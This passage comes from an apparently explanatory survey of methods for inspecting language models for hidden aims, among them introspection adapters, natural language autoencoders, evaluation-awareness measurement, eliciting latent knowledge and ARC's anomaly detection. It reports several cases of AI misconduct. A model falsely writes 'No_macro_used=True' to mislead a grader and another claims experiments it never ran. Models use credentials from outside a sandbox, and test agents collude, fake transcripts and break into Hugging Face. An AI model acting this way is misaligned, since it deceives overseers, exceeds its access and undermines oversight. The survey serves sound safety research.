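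Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly draws out knowledge that the models already have. Their evidence is that a far smaller adapter, confined to one layer of Qwen3-14B, achieved 68.9 per cent of the full adapter's performance. Such a small change seems unlikely to teach a model much about itself. They don't claim that the reports depend on privileged access in the strict sense. Showing that would require testing whether an outsider trained on the same models could do as well.

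### Changes that nobody planted

Researchers had chosen and implanted all the behaviours in the adapter's training. Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways its developer didn't intend, such as by making a customer-service model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published. They measured how each model's responses to 1,523 harmful requests differed from those of its base model, and trained adapters to make the models report whether they had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories, such as fraud or cyberattacks.

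They compared a standard adapter with one they designed, which processes the base model's output separately from the change that fine-tuning made to it. They also trained a probe to predict the same answers from the models' activations. The figures below average several accuracy measures over two base models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
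|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Yoshida and colleagues' adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

Without an adapter, the models' accounts of how they had changed were more misleading than helpful. Training helped a great deal, but the probe did better than either adapter when the models were familiar and the categories were new. The hardest test, with new models and new categories, is closest to what an inspector would face. On this test, the best adapter was only moderately better than always giving the most common answer. For Gemma3-12B, it was 51.9 per cent accurate at judging whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither, compared with 51.0 per cent for that baseline.

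Unlike the probe, an adapter can describe the change in words. Models with adapters wrote much better reports than models without them in every comparison. But the training and the grading both relied on reports that a language model had written after reading the target's answers to the harmful requests, and a developer who has those answers can read them herself. The adapter would be most useful for quickly screening many fine-tuned models to decide which to test properly.

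### A target with a reason to hide its aims

No target model in these experiments was trying to defeat the method. AuditBench's models had learned to deny their behaviour, and the adapter often overcame that habit, but such a habit is easier to undo than a deliberate attempt to mislead the trainers. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the explanations would stay informative if a model had something to hide.

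Even the models in the study sometimes gave reasons that didn't match their decisions. Given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled every predictor that read them.

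When researchers train a model to report its own unusual behaviours, they can reward it only for reporting behaviours they already know about. A model that learned to report only what its trainers planted would earn the same reward as one that learned to report everything unusual about itself. It could therefore describe every planted behaviour and leave out an aim of its own.

One of Shenoy and colleagues' experiments gives some idea of how well disclosure extends beyond what the trainers planted. They trained an adapter on a base model that already had a hidden behaviour, without teaching the adapter to report it. The model still described the behaviour in 8 to 10 per cent of responses. When they added the same behaviours only after training the adapter, the rate was 22 to 26 per cent. The adapter therefore got the model to disclose a behaviour that the adapter's training had ignored, but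 less reliably. An aim that a base model acquired during its original training would be in the same position, since it would also be present before the adapter was trained.

Whoever controls the training can also control what the model reveals. Zhong and colleagues, for example, taught some of their models to give false reasons. Training can also unintentionally change what a model reveals. When Shenoy and colleagues included harmless role-playing models in the adapter's training, its average rate of describing misaligned behaviour in AuditBench fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. They suspect that the many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report a harmful one.

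A developer can choose the training examples and check that the adapter works on behaviours she has planted. She also has the access needed to check self-reports against experiments or other evidence from the model's internals, as Li and colleagues advise whenever the stakes are high. An outside auditor, or an AI system that has to decide whether to trust another company's model, may have only the developer's word for how the adapter was made. To train its own adapter, the AI system would need the base model's weights and hundreds of fine-tuned copies with known behaviours.

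## Use of machine inspectors on released models

Anthropic has used machine inspectors on models it was about to release. Nobody had planted a flaw in these models, so nobody knew in advance what there was to find. The clearest case began with a bug that made early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language.

### From replies in Russian to faulty training data

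In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who wrote in English and mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into text, over the conversation. Its descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

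They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and counted how often the NLA's descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language the model eventually used well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This comparison matters because NLAs often produce false details, and one that tended to describe nonexistent foreign speakers would have named other languages too.

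The fixation often began before the prompt contained any plausible clue, so the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English for fine-tuning but left the replies in the original language, a model trained on those pairs would learn to guess each user's native language from very slight hints. The researchers later found training data like this.

The match is good evidence, although retraining the model without the faulty examples would have been a stronger test. It's less clear how much the NLA contributed, because a developer who saw English questions with Russian answers might have searched the training data for similar pairs anyway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that they can't think of a question for an activation oracle that would have led them to the same observation. An outside auditor, or an AI system inspecting the model for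 its own purposes, could have formed the same hypothesis but would have had no training data to check it against.

The inspection revealed a mistaken belief about the user. Someone who read only the replies might have thought the model preferred Russian, and so expected it to use Russian with everyone.

### Telling a motive from a mistake

An automated audit of Opus 4.6's behaviour found that the model sometimes ignored what its tools returned. In one test, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

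The model could have been deceiving the user or relying on its own arithmetic. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that stored answer. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

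They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. The graph supports the account of where the answer came from, but it is weaker evidence about intent. The conclusion about intent rests mainly on the absence of earlier references to deception, and an NLA can leave things out.

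During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task with an instruction not to use macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was thinking about whoever would grade the task and meant the line to mislead them, although nothing it wrote mentioned a grader.

To study this kind of motive in a controlled setting, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The researchers took the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between these two activations to the model's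 activation at that point made it give odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect.

This is better causal evidence than a similar experiment with a poem, in which the researchers changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". The edited description in that experiment contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made that word more likely, whereas the edit from "reward" to "penalty" didn't mention a number. However, the behaviour depended on details such as the size of the reward, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment therefore shows that a reward can drive one choice in an artificial setting, but not that the model has a stable goal.

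### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

A developer tests a model to predict what it will do in real use. If the model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, the results are weaker evidence of its goals. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but others may suspect one without writing it down.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after being told that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

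Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned such observations into a measurement. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and obtained an NLA description of each one. A language model then graded whether each description referred to an evaluation, and the transcript counted as aware if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them, so the grader interprets descriptions much as people do, but this doesn't show that the descriptions are true of the model.

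Because a single description is enough to flag a transcript, false alarms are a serious concern. With 50 descriptions per transcript, an error rate of one description in a thousand would wrongly flag 4.9 per cent of transcripts. The researchers therefore needed transcripts from real use for comparison. The method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

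They took this 4 per cent as an approximate noise floor. The measured rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed awareness in words. Anthropic reports rates of 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on its website. Those first two rates are well above the noise floor. Rates just above 5 per cent are less certain, because 2 flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 per cent.

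### Three substitutes for a known answer

Nobody can look up what Opus 4.6 really believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect its belief and checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared evaluation transcripts with transcripts from real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.
- **Steering.** They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this difference raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered the measurement.
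- **Realistic wording.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is partly circular. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have been describing the vector itself. The realistic rewrites avoid this problem because they change only the text.

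None of the three manipulations fully distinguishes a model that believes it is being tested from one that only recognises the style of a test question. The grader counted phrases such as "a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). But a model could write that without believing it was being tested, just as a student can recognise an old exam question in a textbook without thinking she is sitting an exam. Realistic wording removes both the style and the reason for suspicion, so it would lower measured awareness in either case.

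A developer could also ask the model whether a transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model that is asked can put together clues it hadn't connected while responding, and because it might not answer honestly. They warn that their figures are useful only for comparisons, so a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model thought it was in a test 20 per cent of the time.

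On the blackmail test, the NLA measured less awareness than the model expressed in words. Sampling explains part of the gap. If a response of 5,000 tokens contains one 30-token remark about a test, a random sample of 50 tokens will include part of it only about 26 per cent of the time. But the researchers found that the NLA's descriptions showed no sign of awareness even for tokens next to such remarks, so it was missing something the model was writing at that moment. They could detect this failure only because the model had expressed its awareness in the response.

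### Automated inspections in system cards

Developers release many new models with a report called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an inspection done mostly by AI systems. A Claude agent with an NLA read transcripts and looked for places where the model's activations differed from what it said or did. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

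Anthropic lists ten patterns. In some, the model left out a caveat it thought was important, or acted as though the user had approved something they hadn't. In another, it reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action it seemed to have already decided on. Anthropic judged that the patterns resembled those in earlier models and that none indicated significant misalignment.

One of its two worked examples comes from a coding session in which the model could not run code. The model wrote two strategies for a game's computer opponent and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The NLA described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". It was clear from the transcript that the claim was false, but the NLA added evidence that the model knew this. That matters because a lie and a confused memory need different corrections.

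In the other example, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many simulated months. The model behaved well and kept directing the user toward friends and a therapist, but the NLA described the conversation as a graded exercise, so it is unclear whether the model would be as careful with a real user. Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play or a test, which gives the NLA's description some support.

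These findings were checked less thoroughly than those from Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes people reviewing them, but doesn't describe searching the training data or experimenting on the activations. The inspection also covered only transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning, so it would have missed an aim that never led to suspicious behaviour. The activations it used came from an early version of the model.

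Good test results can also be ambiguous. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. The lower rate may mean that the model keeps to limits more reliably, or that it is better at detecting tests. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

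### Inferring a motive from 70,000 messages

Machine inspectors have also helped establish a motive from text alone. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research tried to work out why.

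About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and each would have had to read nearly 500 of these an hour, eight hours a day, to cover them all. They also had about 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable".

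METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, so they had the answers days before the attack. They held back from submitting these flags because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag in the wrong way. The attack grew out of their projects to get round this check.

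As far as METR knows, the check didn't exist. An investigator who assumed that the agents understood the scoring could not have explained why they kept looking for ways to cheat when they already had working flags. The agents' messages and written reasoning revealed the false belief that motivated them.

The evidence had weaknesses. METR's automated classifier was especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two categories. The agents had also faked parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only on a small scale, and a target that edits text can mislead a machine inspector that reads it.

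### How much a clean report is worth

Researchers could corroborate several of these findings with training data, causal experiments or other records. They can't count the aims their inspectors missed, because released models have no list of planted flaws to check against. For example, Anthropic reports in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that a grader model scored 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities and gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. That could mean the tested model wasn't sandbagging or that the grader couldn't detect it.

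How reassuring such a report should be depends on the inspector's detection rate. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden aim before the inspection and $d$ the probability that the inspector would find one. If it never raises false alarms, the probability of a hidden aim after a clean report is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10 per cent. With a detection rate of 90 per cent, a clean report lowers the probability to about 1 per cent. The best rate that agents with an NLA and no training data achieved on the chocolate model was 15 per cent. At that rate, a clean report lowers the probability only to 8.6 per cent. Nobody has measured the detection rate for aims that arise naturally.

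Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons. The *Risk Report* cites Anthropic's alignment testing as one reason to think that severe, unknown misalignment is unlikely. Among its limitations, it lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

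## Whether finding a goal requires human concepts

The AI systems that Anthropic used to inspect its released models reported in English. If one of those models had an aim that English has no word for, the reports could have left it out for that reason. An inspector that didn't depend on human concepts might find such an aim, but it would still have to report it somehow. Whether an inspector has to think in human concepts to reach a conclusion about a goal is therefore a separate question from whether it has to state the conclusion in them.

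Finding a goal doesn't seem to require thinking in human concepts, whether the user is a person or an AI system. A doctor can act on a scan without following the mathematics that turned the scanner's measurements into a picture, and TrojAI's detectors identified backdoors fairly accurately from statistics of a model's weights. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs at least part of the conclusion stated in human concepts, because she cares about things like deception and harm to users. An AI system inspecting a target for its own purposes mainly needs to predict what the target will do with a task, and it can use any internal representation that predicts this well. It also needs some standard for what counts as doing the task badly, and if the system works for people, that standard comes partly from them.

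### What a short account leaves out

If a network's weights take up $n$ bits and an inspector's account of the network takes up $k$ bits, there are $2^n$ possible settings of the weights but only $2^k$ possible accounts. On average, $2^{n-k}$ settings share each account. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits. A page of 3,000 characters holds about 24,000 bits, so a million such pages would hold less than a fifth as many bits as the weights.

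This count overstates the loss, because many settings of the weights produce the same behavior and training reaches only a small, structured part of the possible settings. Still, an account much shorter than the network will usually treat some different networks as the same. An inspector could avoid giving an account by running the network on every input, but there are far too many inputs. An inspector that does less work has to treat many inputs alike.

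An inspector that isn't limited to human concepts can choose which differences to keep, though it can't keep them all. A person tends to keep the differences she has words for.

To see what the choice can cost, suppose a model picks between options that differ in two quantities, $a$ and $b$, and values each option at $0.7a + 0.3b$. An inspector labels it "wants $a$". The model then gets a choice between $(a=5, b=0)$ and $(a=4, b=4)$. The label predicts that it will take the first option, which has more $a$. But the model scores the two options

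$$0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 0 = 3.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 4 = 4.0$$

and takes the second. In general, it gives up some $a$ whenever it gains more than $7/3$ as much $b$. If such trades are rare, the label will predict nearly every choice correctly.

Whether the error matters for trust depends on what $b$ is and whether the model will meet such trades. If $a$ is working code and $b$ is tidy formatting, a developer loses little by not knowing about $b$. If $b$ is the model's own access to the company's servers, the label could lead her to give the model a job she should have withheld. Her tests might not reveal the error, because $b$ is always zero in a sandbox that offers no access, so the label is correct in every test. A more capable model would also find more options, so it would be more likely to find one that gains a lot of $b$ by giving up a little $a$.

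The description "wants $a$" fails because it leaves out $b$, not because it's in English. A longer English description, "wants $a$, and cares slightly less than half as much about $b$", predicts this choice correctly. A machine inspector would have an advantage if $b$ had no name, or if there were thousands of such quantities and it could invent a single term for the whole sum.

### Translating what a model represents

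An inspector that finds an unfamiliar quantity inside a model has to relate it to something its user understands. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine how training a model to do this could go wrong. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some actions might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict this footage accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though the footage doesn't show it.

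The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can supply correct answers only for simple cases, so they train it on those and hope that it will also answer honestly in hard ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- The **direct translator** converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
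- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and answers that.

They give the same answers whenever a person can tell what happened. When the tampering is good enough to fool people, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favour the translator. One is to penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning while a translator needs only some definitions. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms, or as the fields of physics, the translator needs longer and longer definitions of "diamond" and "vault". The simulator stays the same size, so at some point it becomes the simpler of the two.

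Another idea is to favour reporters that use early steps of the predictor's computation, because the predictor presumably computes where the diamond is before it computes the footage. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. When the camera is rigged, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that relies on early steps could therefore answer according to what people will believe.

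These are worst cases. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would usually produce a simulator, and they find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate. But the concern applies to existing activation readers. Activation oracles learn from questions that researchers can already answer, and NLAs start from a language model's summaries of the text. Either could learn to say what a capable reader would infer, and its answers would look accurate wherever anyone could check them.

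Questions about goals are harder than questions about diamonds in one respect. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the outside world rather than about what an AI is trying to do, because people know exactly what they mean by a camera that shows something false. A translator needs a human concept to translate into, so if the quantity $b$ corresponds to nothing in a person's picture of the world, even a perfect direct translator cannot answer questions about it.

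A developer may not always need to know a model's goal. If she could get honest reports of what each proposed action would lead to, she could reject the harmful ones without learning why the model proposed them. But she would need a report for every action, whereas a correct account of the goal would let her predict many actions at once.

### When two minds must share a concept

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical result about when translation has to be possible. Two idealised reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$ with their own hidden variable, called a latent. The result concerns when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

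Her latent $\Lambda$ has to meet two conditions. The first, mediation, requires that once she knows $\Lambda$, neither observable tells her anything more about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Bob's latent must meet this condition too. The second condition, redundancy, requires that either observable alone be enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

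where $H$ measures remaining uncertainty. A latent that meets both is "natural". The temperature of a gas is roughly natural for two distant portions of it. Either portion reveals the temperature, and once someone knows it, the exact state of one portion says nothing about the state of the other.

Naturalness is sufficient because everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common must pass through Bob's latent. This includes $\Lambda$, so Bob's latent must contain it. Naturalness is also necessary, because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of his in both cases, each observable must determine it.

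We can apply the result to a goal by treating two large batches of a model's choices as the observables. For the model that values $0.7a + 0.3b$, an inspector can work out the weights from either batch if the choices are varied enough. Once she knows them, seeing one batch barely helps her predict the other. The weights are then approximately natural, and any other inspector that fully explains how the two batches are connected must have them in some form, whether or not it uses human concepts.

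The label "wants $a$" meets only one of the conditions. Either batch would reveal the label, but someone who knows only the label can still learn from the first batch how the model will trade $a$ for $b$ in the second. In a similar example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and takes the median of each batch, which shows only whether heads or tails came up more often. Their theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, out of a possible 1. But the median doesn't determine the bias, just as "wants $a$" doesn't determine the weights.

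The guarantee doesn't hold if either condition fails. In CoinRun's training levels, the agent's behaviour fitted several goals, so a batch of those levels couldn't have shown which goal it had, and two inspectors could have explained the behaviour with concepts that didn't match. Wentworth and Lorell also note that a natural latent doesn't always exist. Their theorem covers only things about which both parties make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply where a machine inspector would be most useful, which is where it predicts a model's behaviour better than people can.

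Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't provide a way to find the translation, only assurance that one exists. Wentworth and Lorell say the two parties still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The translation function could also be enormously complicated, which is the situation Christiano and colleagues worry about.

### Teaching people new concepts

People can learn new concepts, so a machine inspector's findings need not be limited to concepts its user already has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) using AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any person by playing only against itself. They extracted chess concepts from the program and found positions that exemplify each one. Four top grandmasters studied such positions, and all four improved at solving them.

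Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may use chess concepts that were new to people, and that people can learn them. But they tested only four grandmasters, and few developers will be as skilled in their own field as a grandmaster is at chess. The concepts were also about how to win, and everybody already knew that winning was AlphaZero's goal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can learn a machine's methods than that they can learn an unfamiliar goal.

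But it does suggest a way to communicate such an aim. An inspector with no word for $b$ could show a developer pairs of options and which option the model takes from each pair. After enough pairs like $(5, 0)$ and $(4, 4)$, the developer might be able to predict the next choice, and she would probably want to name $b$.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines whose concepts differ, and argue that researchers should coin new words for these concepts. They think a good new word is general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise. By this standard, "wants $a$" is too general, and a printout of every weight would be too detailed.

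In one demonstration, researchers made a new word that controls how long a language model's answers are and another that makes its answers more varied. In both cases, people taught the model a concept they already understood. Learning a model's concept of something it wants would be the opposite task, and the demonstration doesn't show how difficult that is.

### What descriptions in words seem to miss

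The more of a model's computation words can capture, the less a developer loses by requiring explanations in words. The best NLAs leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variance in a model's activations unexplained, but this figure doesn't measure how much words can't express. It is an even worse guide to what they would miss about goals, because a goal that barely changes the activations has little effect on the figure.

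In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results, explained variance was only loosely related to useful content. Their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than the ones for two smaller models, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. This comparison is rough because each NLA described a different model. Some of the unexplained variance may also come from imperfect training rather than a limit of language. Training raised the Opus 4.6 NLA's score on a classification test only from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers suggest that the missing information may be hard for even a perfect verbaliser to put into words, that it may be absent from the activation, or that the test may be noisy.

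A more direct approach is to look for the internal states that a model can put into words and ask what lies outside them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to an activation in layer $\ell$ would alter the final layer at the current token and all later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

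$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into word scores, as the logit lens does, gives a list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over prompts separates the model's general readiness to mention something from how the model uses it in one particular prompt.

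Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that a few of these words can account for. Most of the features they examined lie outside it. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This suggests that an aim used in deliberate planning will tend to pass through states the model can put into words. An aim that works more like a habit, as the coin agent's may have, might not pass through such states.

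The lens also picked up signs of planted aims. In a model trained to appease the biases of reward models, it returned "reward" and "bias", and in one disposed to write malicious code, it returned "secretly" and "trick". Those words would have given an investigator a good start, but they don't show how the concepts are connected. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives only an approximate and incomplete picture of the states that a model can report and reason with. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. People had designed the training that produced both aims, so suitable words were available. The lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it couldn't have named an aim that no token describes.

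Backdoor triggers may also be hard to describe in human concepts, because a trigger can be an arbitrary pattern with no short description. With Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, for example, models reported that they no longer refused harmful requests, but not that a cipher triggered this behavior. The omission may be due to gaps in the adapter's training or to difficulty putting the trigger into words. Either way, a report can correctly describe a model's behavior but omit what triggers it.

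### Explanations that nobody needs to read

In its later work *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) drops the requirement that a person understand the explanation. ARC expects most networks to contain structure too complex for people to understand fully, so it proposes writing the explanation in a formal language. The explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, which avoids much of the loss that comes with a short explanation. An algorithm would use it to calculate how likely the network is to do something catastrophic.

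A simple example shows what the algorithm would gain. Suppose that an output counts as catastrophic only if three separate things are true of it, and that each is true for one input in a million. If the explanation establishes that the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Finding this out by running the network would take about $10^{18}$ inputs. With the explanation, about 3 million are enough to measure the three separate rates. ARC's more modest general target is for the algorithm to be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. ARC hopes the algorithm would do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

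So far it has reached that target only for simpler networks. The algorithm in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* predicts a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of testing on random inputs with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer because nobody had optimised the code. These networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing and had no goals to find. ARC says that trained networks will require additional methods.

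In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a trained network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

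Even if the plan succeeds, it needs human concepts to specify what to look for. The algorithm estimates how often a separate program, the catastrophe detector, will flag an output, and somebody has to build a detector that recognises what people would call a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center suggests building one from language models, but warns that a cleverer target network might fool it. So although the inspector can reason about the network in terms that nobody understands, its conclusion has to be about something people care about.

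The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a conclusion with even less content, that a model has done a familiar thing for an unfamiliar reason. In its example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. An algorithm first finds an explanation for why the diamond appears on camera when it really is in the vault, then checks whether that explanation still applies in a new case. If a robber has swapped the diamond for a perfect copy, the footage looks the same but the usual explanation no longer applies, so the algorithm raises an alarm.

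ARC hopes the method would also catch a model that predicts honestly during training only because it wants to survive and make paperclips, then lies once it is in use. The alarm wouldn't identify the paperclip goal, but a developer could still shut the model down and investigate. However, an aim that already shaped the model's behaviour in the trusted cases would be part of the usual explanation. For example, if the trusted cases included recipes with needless chocolate, more chocolate would raise no alarm.

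### Checking a verdict that comes without reasons

The objection to all such verdicts is that users cannot tell a good one from a bad one. A developer who receives only "0.98, safe" has no reasoning to check.

The developer can still check predictions without understanding where they came from. Christiano judges explanations in physics and mathematics partly this way, by whether their implications agree with experiment. If one inspector says "wants $a$" and another returns only a list of predicted choices, the developer can run the model on a thousand new pairs of options and count how often each inspector was right. If the pairs include enough trades of $a$ for $b$, the list will be right more often, and she will have good reason to prefer the second inspector even though it gave her no explanation she can understand.

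Testing works well for checking estimates of common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. After $N$ tests without a catastrophe, a developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about $3/N$, so 10,000 clean tests rule out rates above 0.03 per cent. No feasible number of tests could confirm an estimated rate of $10^{-18}$. The developer could check the inspector on events common enough to count, but would have to assume that its accuracy carries over to rare ones.

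The inspector also has to recognise the outcome when she sees it. If a model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera and it does, the prediction passes the test even if the diamond is not there. An AI system that checks an inspector's predictions can run many more tests than a person, but it has the same problem if its measurements can be tampered with.

Concepts help with both problems because they show the user where to look. A developer who learns that $b$ is access to the company's servers can build a test in which the model has a chance to gain some. An inspector without a word for $b$ could still partly help her by searching for the inputs on which its own predictions differ most from those based on the simplest label, "wants $a$". It would suggest offering the model a choice between $(5, 0)$ and $(4, 4)$, and predict that the model will take $(4, 4)$. She could run that test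 without knowing what $b$ is, and if the prediction came true, she would know that the label was wrong.

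## What a complete analysis of a frontier-scale model would cost

An inspector who analysed an entire network wouldn't have to guess where a goal might be or what to call it. The amount of work depends on what "entire" means. The first level of completeness describes what every component does. The second also explains how the components affect one another. The third accounts for what the network does on every possible input. Only the third level could show that a model has no hidden goal, because such a goal might affect behaviour only on inputs that nobody has tried.

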